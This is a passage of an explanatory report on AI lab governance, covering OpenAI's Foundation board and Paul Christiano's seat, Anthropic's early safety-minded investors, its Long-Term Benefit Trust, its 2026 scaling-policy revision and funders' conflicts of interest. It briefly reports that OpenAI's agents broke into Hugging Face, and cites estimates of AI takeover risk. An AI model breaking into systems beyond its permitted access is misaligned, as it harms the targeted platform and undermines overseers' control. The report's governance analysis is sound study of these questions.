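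In another concession, the Foundation keeps access to OpenAI's research, intellectual property and operational resources, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*. This addresses a problem that Toner and McCauley had faced, since a director who can point to such a commitment is in a stronger position than one who must hope that management volunteers the facts.

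The two boards also overlap heavily, which makes it harder for one to supervise the other. At the trial, Musk's lawyer noted that Altman is chief executive of both the Foundation and the company, and asked whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman said. Delaware had asked for some separation, so at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

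### Paul Christiano's seat

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before that deadline, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, and later advised the US government on testing frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he is joining the company's board as well, but the OpenAI Foundation states that he is only a non-voting observer there. That arrangement fits Delaware's requirement, and in its announcement the Foundation links his appointment to its commitments to the two attorneys general.

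Karnofsky's seat came with a grant and lapsed when he left. Christiano brought no money, and no funder expects him to report what he learns. If he resigns, OpenAI will still be obliged to Delaware to keep at least two members on the Foundation board who are not directors of the company. The position is therefore more durable than one that depends on a donor's importance.

Delaware's condition requires this kind of seat, but it doesn't require OpenAI to fill it with somebody who fears that AI could escape human control. The Foundation's directors chose Christiano, and they could choose a successor who worries less about that risk. Open Philanthropy at least knew that its own leader would attend board meetings while he held the seat.

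Christiano's formal role also suits his concerns better than a general seat would. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). Stopping one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and the staff have less reason to revolt over it. But a model can be dangerous before its release, while the company uses it internally, so a veto on releases could come too late. Christiano is especially worried about what happens when AI systems take over AI research, which they would do inside the company.

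Christiano has been unusually open about his worries. When he joined, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-November he was describing the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year as closer to 10% than 1%. He also argued that labs should immediately stop improving their training algorithms because their security was too weak to prevent theft.

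Toner nearly lost her seat over a much milder paper, so Christiano's freedom to say this is a real change, though he has been in the role for only three months. He spoke as a private citizen, did not report the board's views and would not say where anyone else stood on a pause. His reasons for concern included AI systems' recent results in mathematics, which are public. Listeners can't tell whether something he had seen at OpenAI also affected his estimate, and his duty of confidentiality would normally prevent him from telling them.

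The appointment also limits what Christiano can do elsewhere. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models, but he has to stay out of all its work on OpenAI and all its evaluations of any lab's models. The agency therefore can't use him to find out what OpenAI is doing.

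## What did safety-minded investors learn and change at Anthropic?

Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, and later joined the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. Outsiders worried about AI had a better chance of seeing inside Anthropic and influencing it than they had at any other frontier lab. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and the investors in its first major round included people who had feared advanced AI for years. If buying shares can give outsiders that kind of access and influence, it should have done so at Anthropic.

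### Tallinn's round

Jaan Tallinn met regularly with Dario Amodei while Amodei worked at OpenAI. When Tallinn heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch immediately, according to Semafor. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. Anthropic (2021) listed Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other investors. Amodei said the company expected to focus on research for now.

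Tallinn described his strategy as wanting to "displace money that doesn't care". He assumed that a promising AI start-up would find investors without him, and he later wrote that Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere. But an investor who fears the company's products will not press it to release them, as one who wants a quick return will. Tallinn could therefore do some good just by replacing a more impatient investor, even if he never learned anything confidential or persuaded the company of anything.

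The founders may have wanted the same thing. Tallinn had the impression that they did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, his money helped them keep an independence they already wanted, and it is hard to say how much of their later caution he caused.

He also had doubts about investing at all. He talked to Eliezer Yudkowsky about it around that time, and told Semafor that although a safety-focused lab was great, "this is proliferation". Another lab would add to the competition and might speed everybody up.

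Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was giving large sums to AI safety, led the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Anthropic named Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the other investors. According to Tallinn, FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares, so the largest of the safety-minded investors had no say in electing directors.

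FTX collapsed that November, and the people winding it up later sold its Anthropic shares to repay its customers. A concerned investor displaces an indifferent one only while they own the shares. They also have to keep up with the company's growth, which neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz could have done. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by October 2026. The round Tallinn led was less than a thousandth of that.

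### The director Tallinn wanted

Tallinn had been a director of DeepMind, but at Anthropic he argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser instead of taking one himself. Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, before moving to Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Semafor that he had wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about".

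Tallinn doesn't seem to have explained why he did not want the board seat himself. He had invested in more than 100 start-ups, while Muehlhauser worked on AI full time, so Muehlhauser could probably give the job more attention. But Tallinn learned less about Anthropic than he would have as a director, because Muehlhauser's duty of confidentiality would normally have kept him from passing on what he heard at board meetings.

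Muehlhauser left the board in May 2024. His seat seems to date from the 2021 round, so he would have served about three years. Anthropic announced his departure in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, saying he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser explained that the seat conflicted with that work, which included AI policy advocacy.

Some observers thought the board seat he gave up was more important than his job at Open Philanthropy. One argued that Open Philanthropy could easily have replaced him with somebody who had similar views. Another pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to take over his board seat that July anyway, so he may have given up only a couple of months on the board.

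Very little is known about what Muehlhauser did with his seat on Anthropic's board. During his probable term, Anthropic held back its first model, wrote its first safety policy, took large investments from Google and Amazon, and released Claude 3. There seems to be no public account of how he voted or what he argued for on any of these decisions. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had raised safety and governance concerns at OpenAI, but nobody has said even that much about Muehlhauser at Anthropic.

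### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Moskovitz's talks with Amodei are the best test of what an investor could learn, because Moskovitz cared a great deal about the plan they discussed and heard about it from the chief executive.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented its largest version, Opus, as an advance on the best models then available. In the online arguments that followed, people learned that Moskovitz had come away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier of AI capabilities. His original comment has since been taken down, but other people quoted it.

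Gwern, a well-known independent writer on AI, had the same impression after discussing the subject with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and would wait for a competitor to move first. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude fitted that policy, because Claude 2 was still well behind OpenAI's GPT-4. A critic of Anthropic has since reported, without giving a source, that Singh, one of the investors from FTX, had understood the same thing.

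Some of Anthropic's public statements sounded similar. In March 2023 it wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it had started to release Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Amodei had also said that Anthropic should not race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations' models. Both statements described what Anthropic was doing and thought wise, and neither contained a promise about later models.

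Anthropic's staff replied that the company had made no such commitment. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, wrote that he had looked into its strategy before joining and had never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He described the strategy at that time as "more amorphous", which meant thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing their abilities for the sake of safety research. Other employees later told someone who asked at a social event that holding back might have been a general aim a couple of years earlier, but had never been an explicit policy.

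Hubinger's evidence is useful but limited, because he can report what he learned as a prospective employee but not what Amodei told an investor in private. The accounts are also easier to reconcile than the argument suggests. Amodei may have described a sincere intention, Moskovitz may have heard a promise, and the intention may have changed when ChatGPT set off a commercial race in late 2022. One participant in the discussion reached roughly this conclusion from the public evidence.

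A less charitable explanation is that Amodei kept his words vague because they reassured people whose support he wanted. Several listeners formed the same belief, which makes a mishearing less likely, but they all heard it from Amodei and may all have wanted it to be true. Anthropic does not seem to have published its own account of these conversations. Without one, or a record made at the time, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

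People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 would have broken the commitment. GPT-4 had been public for a year, and one commenter thought Claude 3 had not meaningfully gone beyond it. A word like "meaningfully" is vague enough to allow that defence, but the defence became harder to sustain as Anthropic released more models that advanced the frontier.

### What a spoken assurance is worth

Moskovitz either misunderstood Anthropic's plan or understood a plan that later changed, apparently without anyone telling him. Either way, in early 2024 he may have known less about what Anthropic would do next than a stranger who assumed that a company with billions of dollars of investment would try to build the best product. One sceptic in the discussion made that assumption, and thought hardly any commercial organisation could have kept such a promise.

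A spoken assurance has some value because it shows what a chief executive is willing to tell an investor directly, and one who breaks it loses trust, as Amodei found. But it gives the investor no right to be told when the plan changes. It is also hard to enforce, because investment contracts commonly include a clause making the written documents the whole agreement. Musk had a similar problem at OpenAI, even though Altman had put his enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure in writing.

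Moskovitz and Tallinn could have asked for a written commitment in 2021, when their money mattered most. A promise never to lead the field would have been hard to draft, since someone would have had to decide which tests counted and how far ahead a model had to be. It would have been simpler for Anthropic to agree to tell its early investors before it released a model it expected to be the best in the world, or when it changed its policy on such releases. That would not have stopped Claude 3, but it would have given Moskovitz a chance to object beforehand.

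### Tallinn's verdict

The clearest public test of Tallinn's influence came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their most advanced work for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor the following month. He complained of a "dissonance" in people who worried in private but avoided any public step to deal with the problem.

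The man who had led Anthropic's first major funding round wanted its public support for a pause and did not get it. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said it did not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Anthropic could still have done what the letter asked, which was to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Claude 2, the model it released that summer, was weaker than GPT-4. But what else Anthropic was training during those months is not public, so it could also have ignored the request completely.

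Tallinn still thought Anthropic was "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen". He said the company could have released Claude much earlier but had decided to wait and deal with safety concerns. Anthropic had published much the same account a month before, so his remark doesn't show that being an investor had taught him anything the public didn't know.

The delay in releasing Claude is still the best candidate for something the safety-minded investors changed. Anthropic held Claude back for most of a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and took the lead in the market. Ordinary venture capitalists might well have pushed for an earlier release. If Tallinn and the others helped, they probably did so by not pushing, which meeting minutes would not show. But neither Tallinn nor Anthropic says the investors asked for the delay, and the founders had their own reasons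 for it.

Tallinn later wrote that when he tries to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, he doesn't see it being obviously better. This is a defence against the charge that he did harm, and in it he claims very little influence.

By the time of his interview with Semafor, Google had invested $300 million, more than twice the whole 2021 round. In a leaked memo about seeking money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, Amodei told staff that the implicit promise of investing in future rounds could give investors "some soft power", even without formal control. He thought Anthropic should hold firm if they tried to use it. Tallinn and Moskovitz had little of this power after 2021, because Anthropic soon needed billions of dollars and could get the money from others.

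### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders made the company a public benefit corporation rather than rely indefinitely on finding sympathetic investors. OpenAI later chose the same form for its commercial arm. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis explains the purpose of this form using Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him unfit to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation should have more freedom to refuse such an offer.

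Shareholders normally choose the directors, so directors who are free to protect the public may still lack a reason to do it. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to be accountable to people other than shareholders too. It therefore created a special class of shares, Class T, which carry no right to profits, and gave them to the Trust. The shares let the trustees elect a number of directors that grew over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees hold no stake in Anthropic.

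On paper, this gives the Trust far more power than Tallinn had. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust elects four. An Anthropic employee has written that the company consults the trustees about changes to its safety policy and sends them reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before releasing it. If so, the trustees get information about unreleased models and plans that ordinary shareholders have no right to see.

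Critics doubt that the trustees can or do use their power against the company's leaders. The documents that would settle part of this argument are private, or were until recently. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that the Trust's founding agreement might make it obvious to any reader that the Trust had no real power. In October 2026, the forum user loops found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that this agreement was still unpublished, as was a separate voting agreement that might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Loops presumed that some large majority of shareholders could dissolve the Trust, and hoped the documents would come out when Anthropic went public.

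The Trust has also been slow to fill its seats. It appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. According to an outside observer who pieced the timetable together, it was due to gain a second seat that July and a third in November, which would have given it a majority of the then five-member board. But it did not appoint its second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, until May 2025. In response to such complaints, an Anthropic employee said that the Trust had no deadline and was right to take time to find the right person.

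An empty seat can deprive the Trust's directors of their majority, though. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still vacant in October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, two of whom were Dario and Daniela Amodei. As chief executive, Dario Amodei breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. Until the trustees filled the vacancy, their directors could not outvote the other three on an ordinary question.

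The Trust's appointments also bear on the dispute. Besides Kreps and Hastings, it has appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and apparently Chris Liddell. They are experienced executives, and Narasimhan knows a heavily regulated industry well, but none of them became known for concern about AI. Critics see this as a sign that Anthropic's leaders strongly influence the appointments. The trustees may equally have decided that the board needed people who could run a very large company. An appointment that the executives opposed would be better evidence of independence, but there is no public example of one.

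Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, who have since chosen their own successors. The early members included Christiano and Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left the following April to join the US government's AI safety institute. By October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems fair given this list.

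The fifth place was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left in August, after only about seven months as a trustee, to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who might later want a job at Anthropic have a reason not to annoy its executives, and a longer ban on trustees taking jobs there would remove that reason. Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was too friendly to the company while overseeing it.

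Selling shares to the public will change the balance of power again. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing US companies make before their shares can trade publicly, Anthropic says the Trust will keep its right to elect a majority of directors. The seven founders will jointly hold a single new share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. They could therefore outvote Tallinn, Moskovitz and all other shareholders combined on these matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as also letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the trustees can restrain the founders only while enough employees support the trustees, a limit much like the one OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

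### The 2026 policy revision

The dispute about Claude 3 might have mattered less if Anthropic had put its commitments in writing, which it had begun to do by then. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules about the precautions it would take as its models became more capable. Hubinger argued in March 2024 that the policy had replaced Anthropic's old, vague strategy with a plan to write down commitments that would keep the company from contributing to a catastrophe, and to build and release models only within them.

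Anthropic's most important commitment, described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the AI governance research centre GovAI, was to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the right safeguards were not ready. Critics noticed that later versions of the policy omitted a related promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. They say Anthropic never announced the change.

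On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more demanding list of what the whole industry ought to do. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to keep to that list only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

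Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in an accompanying post. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological knowledge was safe, but they could not show that it was dangerous either, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build; for example, a RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

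That last argument is serious and would apply to any lab, but Anthropic could have considered it just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to change as it learned more. Both can be true, but Anthropic's intention would not help an investor who had relied on the promise.

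The new version does give outsiders more visibility. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and why it thinks the risk is worth taking. The reports must cover some unreleased models, including any that it uses for large-scale research without human direction. Anthropic must also publish goals for improving safety and grade its own progress. It may black out sensitive passages, though in some cases an outside reviewer must see a full or nearly full copy. In 2021, an investor with standard information rights would have received budgets and accounts, but no comparable information about safety.

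No investor or trustee is publicly known to have affected the revision. If Anthropic followed the procedure its employee described, the trustees had a chance to comment before the board approved it. They may have asked for the Risk Reports, opposed the loss of the pause or supported the whole package, but Anthropic mentioned none of this when it explained its reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member defending the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which is the closest thing to evidence from inside the boardroom. Anthropic's explanation does not mention Tallinn or Moskovitz either, and by then they had no director of their own to object on their behalf.

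## Did ties to the labs bias funders or keep them silent?

An investor who fears AI may say nothing when a lab weakens its safety rules because they agree with the decision, don't want to criticize friends, want to protect the value of their shares or have promised confidentiality. Outsiders usually can't tell which, so the silence is poor evidence that the lab is behaving well.

Several people who funded OpenAI and Anthropic had a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias their judgement whether or not it did. These ties came from family, friendship, money and job changes. Confidentiality, by contrast, can stop people from speaking even when their judgement is sound. Holden Karnofsky has had all of these kinds of ties and has also been subject to confidentiality.

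### Housemates and in-laws

When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and also advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in its public write-up of the grant.

The friendship grew out of shared interests. Dario Amodei had been an early admirer of GiveWell, Karnofsky's charity evaluator, and written a guest post for its blog. Few people in 2017 both understood the technology and took its dangers seriously, so a funder that avoided its friends would have had hardly anyone to consult. Still, two of the people advising Open Philanthropy on AI were paid by the organisation it was about to fund, and readers of the write-up couldn't tell how much that had affected the decision.

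These ties probably also gave Karnofsky some of his view into the labs. Someone living with two of a lab's researchers can learn what people there hope for and argue about without reading board papers. But it is hard to be impartial about housemates, and even harder about a spouse's company.

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, joined OpenAI in 2018 and later left with her brother to found Anthropic. Karnofsky gave up his OpenAI board seat because of the potential conflict, but he stayed at Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the outside research on AI safety. In 2023 he told readers of his blog that she had shares in both companies. Recusing himself from every grant that might help or hurt Anthropic would have been much harder than leaving the board, since those grants could cover most of the field. There seems to be no public list of the AI grants he stayed out of.

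Rules about financial interests do not cover social ties. Anthropic describes the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested", which rules out owning shares. At one point the trustees included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Karnofsky and Anthropic's early investors also had close links to the effective altruism movement, so these trustees came from the same circle as the company's funders.

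### What happened to the shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and nearer $1 trillion nine days later. Someone who owned 0.1% of the company would have lost roughly $700 million on paper in those nine days and still had about $1 billion. Anyone in that position would find it hard to be indifferent to bad news about the company.

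Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

The transfer addresses the risk that Moskovitz would profit personally, but he was already a billionaire and was giving his money away, so personal profit was never the most likely source of bias. He cares about what his donations achieve, and if the nonprofit still holds the shares, a higher share price gives it more to spend. Because the couple won't name the nonprofit, outsiders can't check whether they control it or what it funds.

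They also can't check who votes its shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares of two charities. A nonprofit with that arrangement would get the money from its shares while the chief executive voted them.

Jaan Tallinn has described his policy, roughly, as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He has argued that Anthropic would have found the money without him. He also said in an online discussion that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly. That is also when AI shares should do best.

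This treats the shares as a kind of insurance, but the money may not be available in time. In the same discussion, Tallinn blamed a shortfall in his recorded giving partly on the difficulty of turning his assets into cash. He also accepted that the safety work his money supported might not make up for the AI development it supported. If it does not, donating all the gains would not put that right.

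### Wei Dai said no

Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose 1998 proposal for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, also had the chance to invest in Anthropic but declined. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or get involved in something he thought increased the danger, and he wanted to avoid "becoming biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech".

Tallinn called this a fair criticism of his own choice if one accepts functional decision theory. Under that theory, a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. One small investor who stays out changes almost nothing, but if every worried investor stayed out for the same reason, a new lab would lose the backers who make it look responsible. Dai declined to use this argument to support his own decision. He suspects that different people's choices are too weakly linked for the theory to apply to them much,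 and he said he had relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

By refusing to invest in Anthropic, Dai gave up a large profit, which he could have given to safety research, and any information the company shares with investors. In return, he can criticise Anthropic without anyone wondering whether he has a stake in it. He still isn't perfectly neutral, because after turning down so much money on principle, he would like the principle to be right. But he dealt with the risk of bias before he owned any shares, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna held theirs for nearly four years before giving them up.

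### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, after stepping back from running Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2025) reported the hiring in February. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that July for the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that Karnofsky's marriage gave him a big financial stake in Anthropic's success, and that nobody would have seen him as independent wherever he worked.

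This makes the move easier to understand, because he had little reputation for neutrality left to lose. But as an employee he had managers to answer to, so he was less free to publish a damning report about Anthropic than he had been as an outsider with a conflict of interest.

Karnofsky's stated reasons were mostly about where he could do the most good. He said that a competitive frontier company can reduce risk in ways that others can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, put pressure on those rivals to improve by attracting staff through responsible behavior, and gather evidence about what powerful models do. He also argued that too many developers don't want to slow down at all and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, so he rejected the common view that every lab would like to slow down and is only waiting for the others.

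His wife is Anthropic's president, so he has obvious reasons to find this argument convincing, but anyone can still judge it on its merits. Bias is much harder to detect when a funder publishes no argument for a decision, such as rejecting a grant application.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led Open Philanthropy's research on its big-picture views about AI, left for Anthropic in autumn 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the move might be the best way for him to help, although he wasn't sure it was the right decision. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was less confident of that than he would have liked.

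Carlsmith also described the risks of his move to Anthropic in unusual detail. He might come to depend on the salary, or hold shares that made him reluctant to push for anything that would hurt sales. His colleagues might gradually change his views. People might read his move as a stronger endorsement than he intended. He said Anthropic was already absorbing so much of the field's talent that people could become less willing to speak out against the company, and he accepted that he was adding to this problem.

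The terms he had agreed with Anthropic beforehand require its approval for anything he publishes specifically about his work there, but otherwise let him write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also informally keeps its communications staff updated on what he plans to write about AI. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could leave comfortably, and said that if he couldn't write as he wished, he would treat that as a strong reason to go.

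These are sensible precautions, but they protect only Carlsmith's judgement. Moves like his can also affect the people who stay behind. A grant officer weighing a proposal from one of Anthropic's critics may now have friends at the company and hope to work there one day. Nobody has shown publicly that such ties changed a grant decision, and it would be very hard to show, since even the officer might not notice the influence.

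### What confidentiality hides

Moskovitz was also a board observer at Anthropic. He mentioned the role in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* in October 2025, and the *New York Times* described it in the past tense a year later. It is unclear when the role began. If he already had it when Claude 3 came out in March 2024, even observing the board had not corrected his belief that Anthropic would avoid advancing the frontier.

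He told Stratechery that there was a "super real tension" between wanting safety and supporting companies whose work might create dangerous capabilities, and that he did not feel he had resolved it. He was open about feeling torn, but an observer who has promised confidentiality cannot say which board decision made him feel that way. Open Philanthropy's staff were similarly unable to describe what Karnofsky's seat had changed at OpenAI.

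This secrecy tends to favour the labs. People with inside knowledge can say they trust a company without giving details, but if they are alarmed, they usually have to reveal what they promised to keep secret before anyone believes them.

One Anthropic employee, answering a long public attack on the company, wrote that he strongly disagreed and that his views drew on a lot of non-public information, which readers could not check. He had written down in advance a list of events that would make him resign, such as a severe or wilful breach of Anthropic's safety policy, but would not publish the full list. He had also resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay.

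Funders could do something similar and publish it. Before buying shares, an investor could list the actions by the lab that would lead them to sell or to criticise it in public. If the investor then stayed silent, outsiders could check the lab's actions against the list, even without seeing confidential papers. None of the funders discussed here seems to have done this.

### Who will pay Anthropic's critics?

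Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At a market value of $1 trillion, the company's pledge alone would be worth about $50 billion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI also goes public.

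Most of that money may go to other causes, but AI safety is a small field. If it received 1% of Berger's $40 billion, that would be $400 million a year. Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research, one of the better-known AI safety nonprofits, was $36 million.

In 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum made a strong case that donations from Anthropic's newly rich staff will weaken criticism of the company. Staff give to groups whose work they admire, and their idea of good safety work comes partly from their colleagues. Groups that test models or produce research Anthropic can use therefore do well, while groups that want to halt its work get little, and everybody else notices. After some years, few organisations could publish a finding that seriously hurt Anthropic without risking their funding, even if nobody at the company had threatened them and no donor had ever tried to suppress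 a finding.

On this argument, the field loses its ability to criticise, which matters even if Anthropic deserves no criticism now. A research institute that depends on a drug company's money has the same problem even when the company's drugs work. AI safety may be more exposed to this problem than most charitable work, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes a grant prevented in the way a malaria charity can count deaths. Funders therefore rely on the judgement of experts, many of whom work at the labs.

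The forum contributor also gave reasons to doubt the argument. Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree with one another, and some may fund its opponents. Governments and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur also pay for work on AI. The contributor predicted that within five years, wealth from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups calling for binding limits on AI would grow more slowly than the rest. The argument relies on these predictions because the contributor had no figures for the current percentage.

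Stan also worries that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A fall in Anthropic's share price could shrink the budgets of the groups that monitor the company. That might happen just after an accident at a lab, when the public would need those groups most.

Redwood is the best evidence so far against these concerns. OpenAI brought it in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a funder with ties to the labs had paid for expertise that was useful in a serious incident. But the investigation was of OpenAI, and a donor with Anthropic shares loses nothing when Anthropic's main competitor looks bad. An equally unwelcome investigation of Anthropic would be a much better test.

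Another forum user suggested a firewall, in which donors with Anthropic wealth provide the money and people without such ties choose the grants. This would help most if the donors committed the money for many years, because grantmakers who need a new gift every year will still worry about annoying the donors.

### What research on medicine suggests

Medical researchers have studied the effects of funding for decades. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared studies of drugs and devices sponsored by their manufacturers with studies that were not. The sponsored studies were about 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

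This only partly applies to the funders of AI labs. Drug companies pay researchers, who may need another grant next year. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy put money into the labs, and a donor can criticise a lab without losing an income. A donor may still want to believe that an old gift did good, but the Cochrane review didn't measure that.

Experts who have a financial tie and offer an opinion are a closer comparison. In 2010 Amy Wang and colleagues examined about 200 articles on whether the diabetes drug rosiglitazone caused heart attacks. Authors with a favourable view of its safety were more than three times as likely to have financial ties to makers of diabetes drugs as those with an unfavourable view. The money may have changed their minds, or the companies may have sought out doctors who already liked their products. Any study of Anthropic's investors would have the same problem,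 since Tallinn and Moskovitz backed its founders partly because they already thought well of them.

Disclosure may also be a weaker remedy than it looks. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough to compensate. A grantmaker with a reputation to protect may behave better than a volunteer in an experiment. But knowing that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president doesn't tell a reader how far to discount what he says about the company.

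There is less evidence from technology. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that about half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. They did not measure whether the money changed anyone's findings.

The medical results will apply more directly as Anthropic's wealth reaches research groups. A nonprofit that depends on gifts from Anthropic's founders will be in much the same position as a researcher who depends on a drug company. The nonprofit may have more room for bias, because researchers usually have to state in advance what a drug trial will measure, while a report on a lab's conduct rests heavily on judgement.

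### Have the funders kept quiet?

The funders have not been completely silent. In 2023, Tallinn criticised Anthropic and other labs he had funded, while he had money in them. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the *New York Times* published a statement from Moskovitz that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He added, "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

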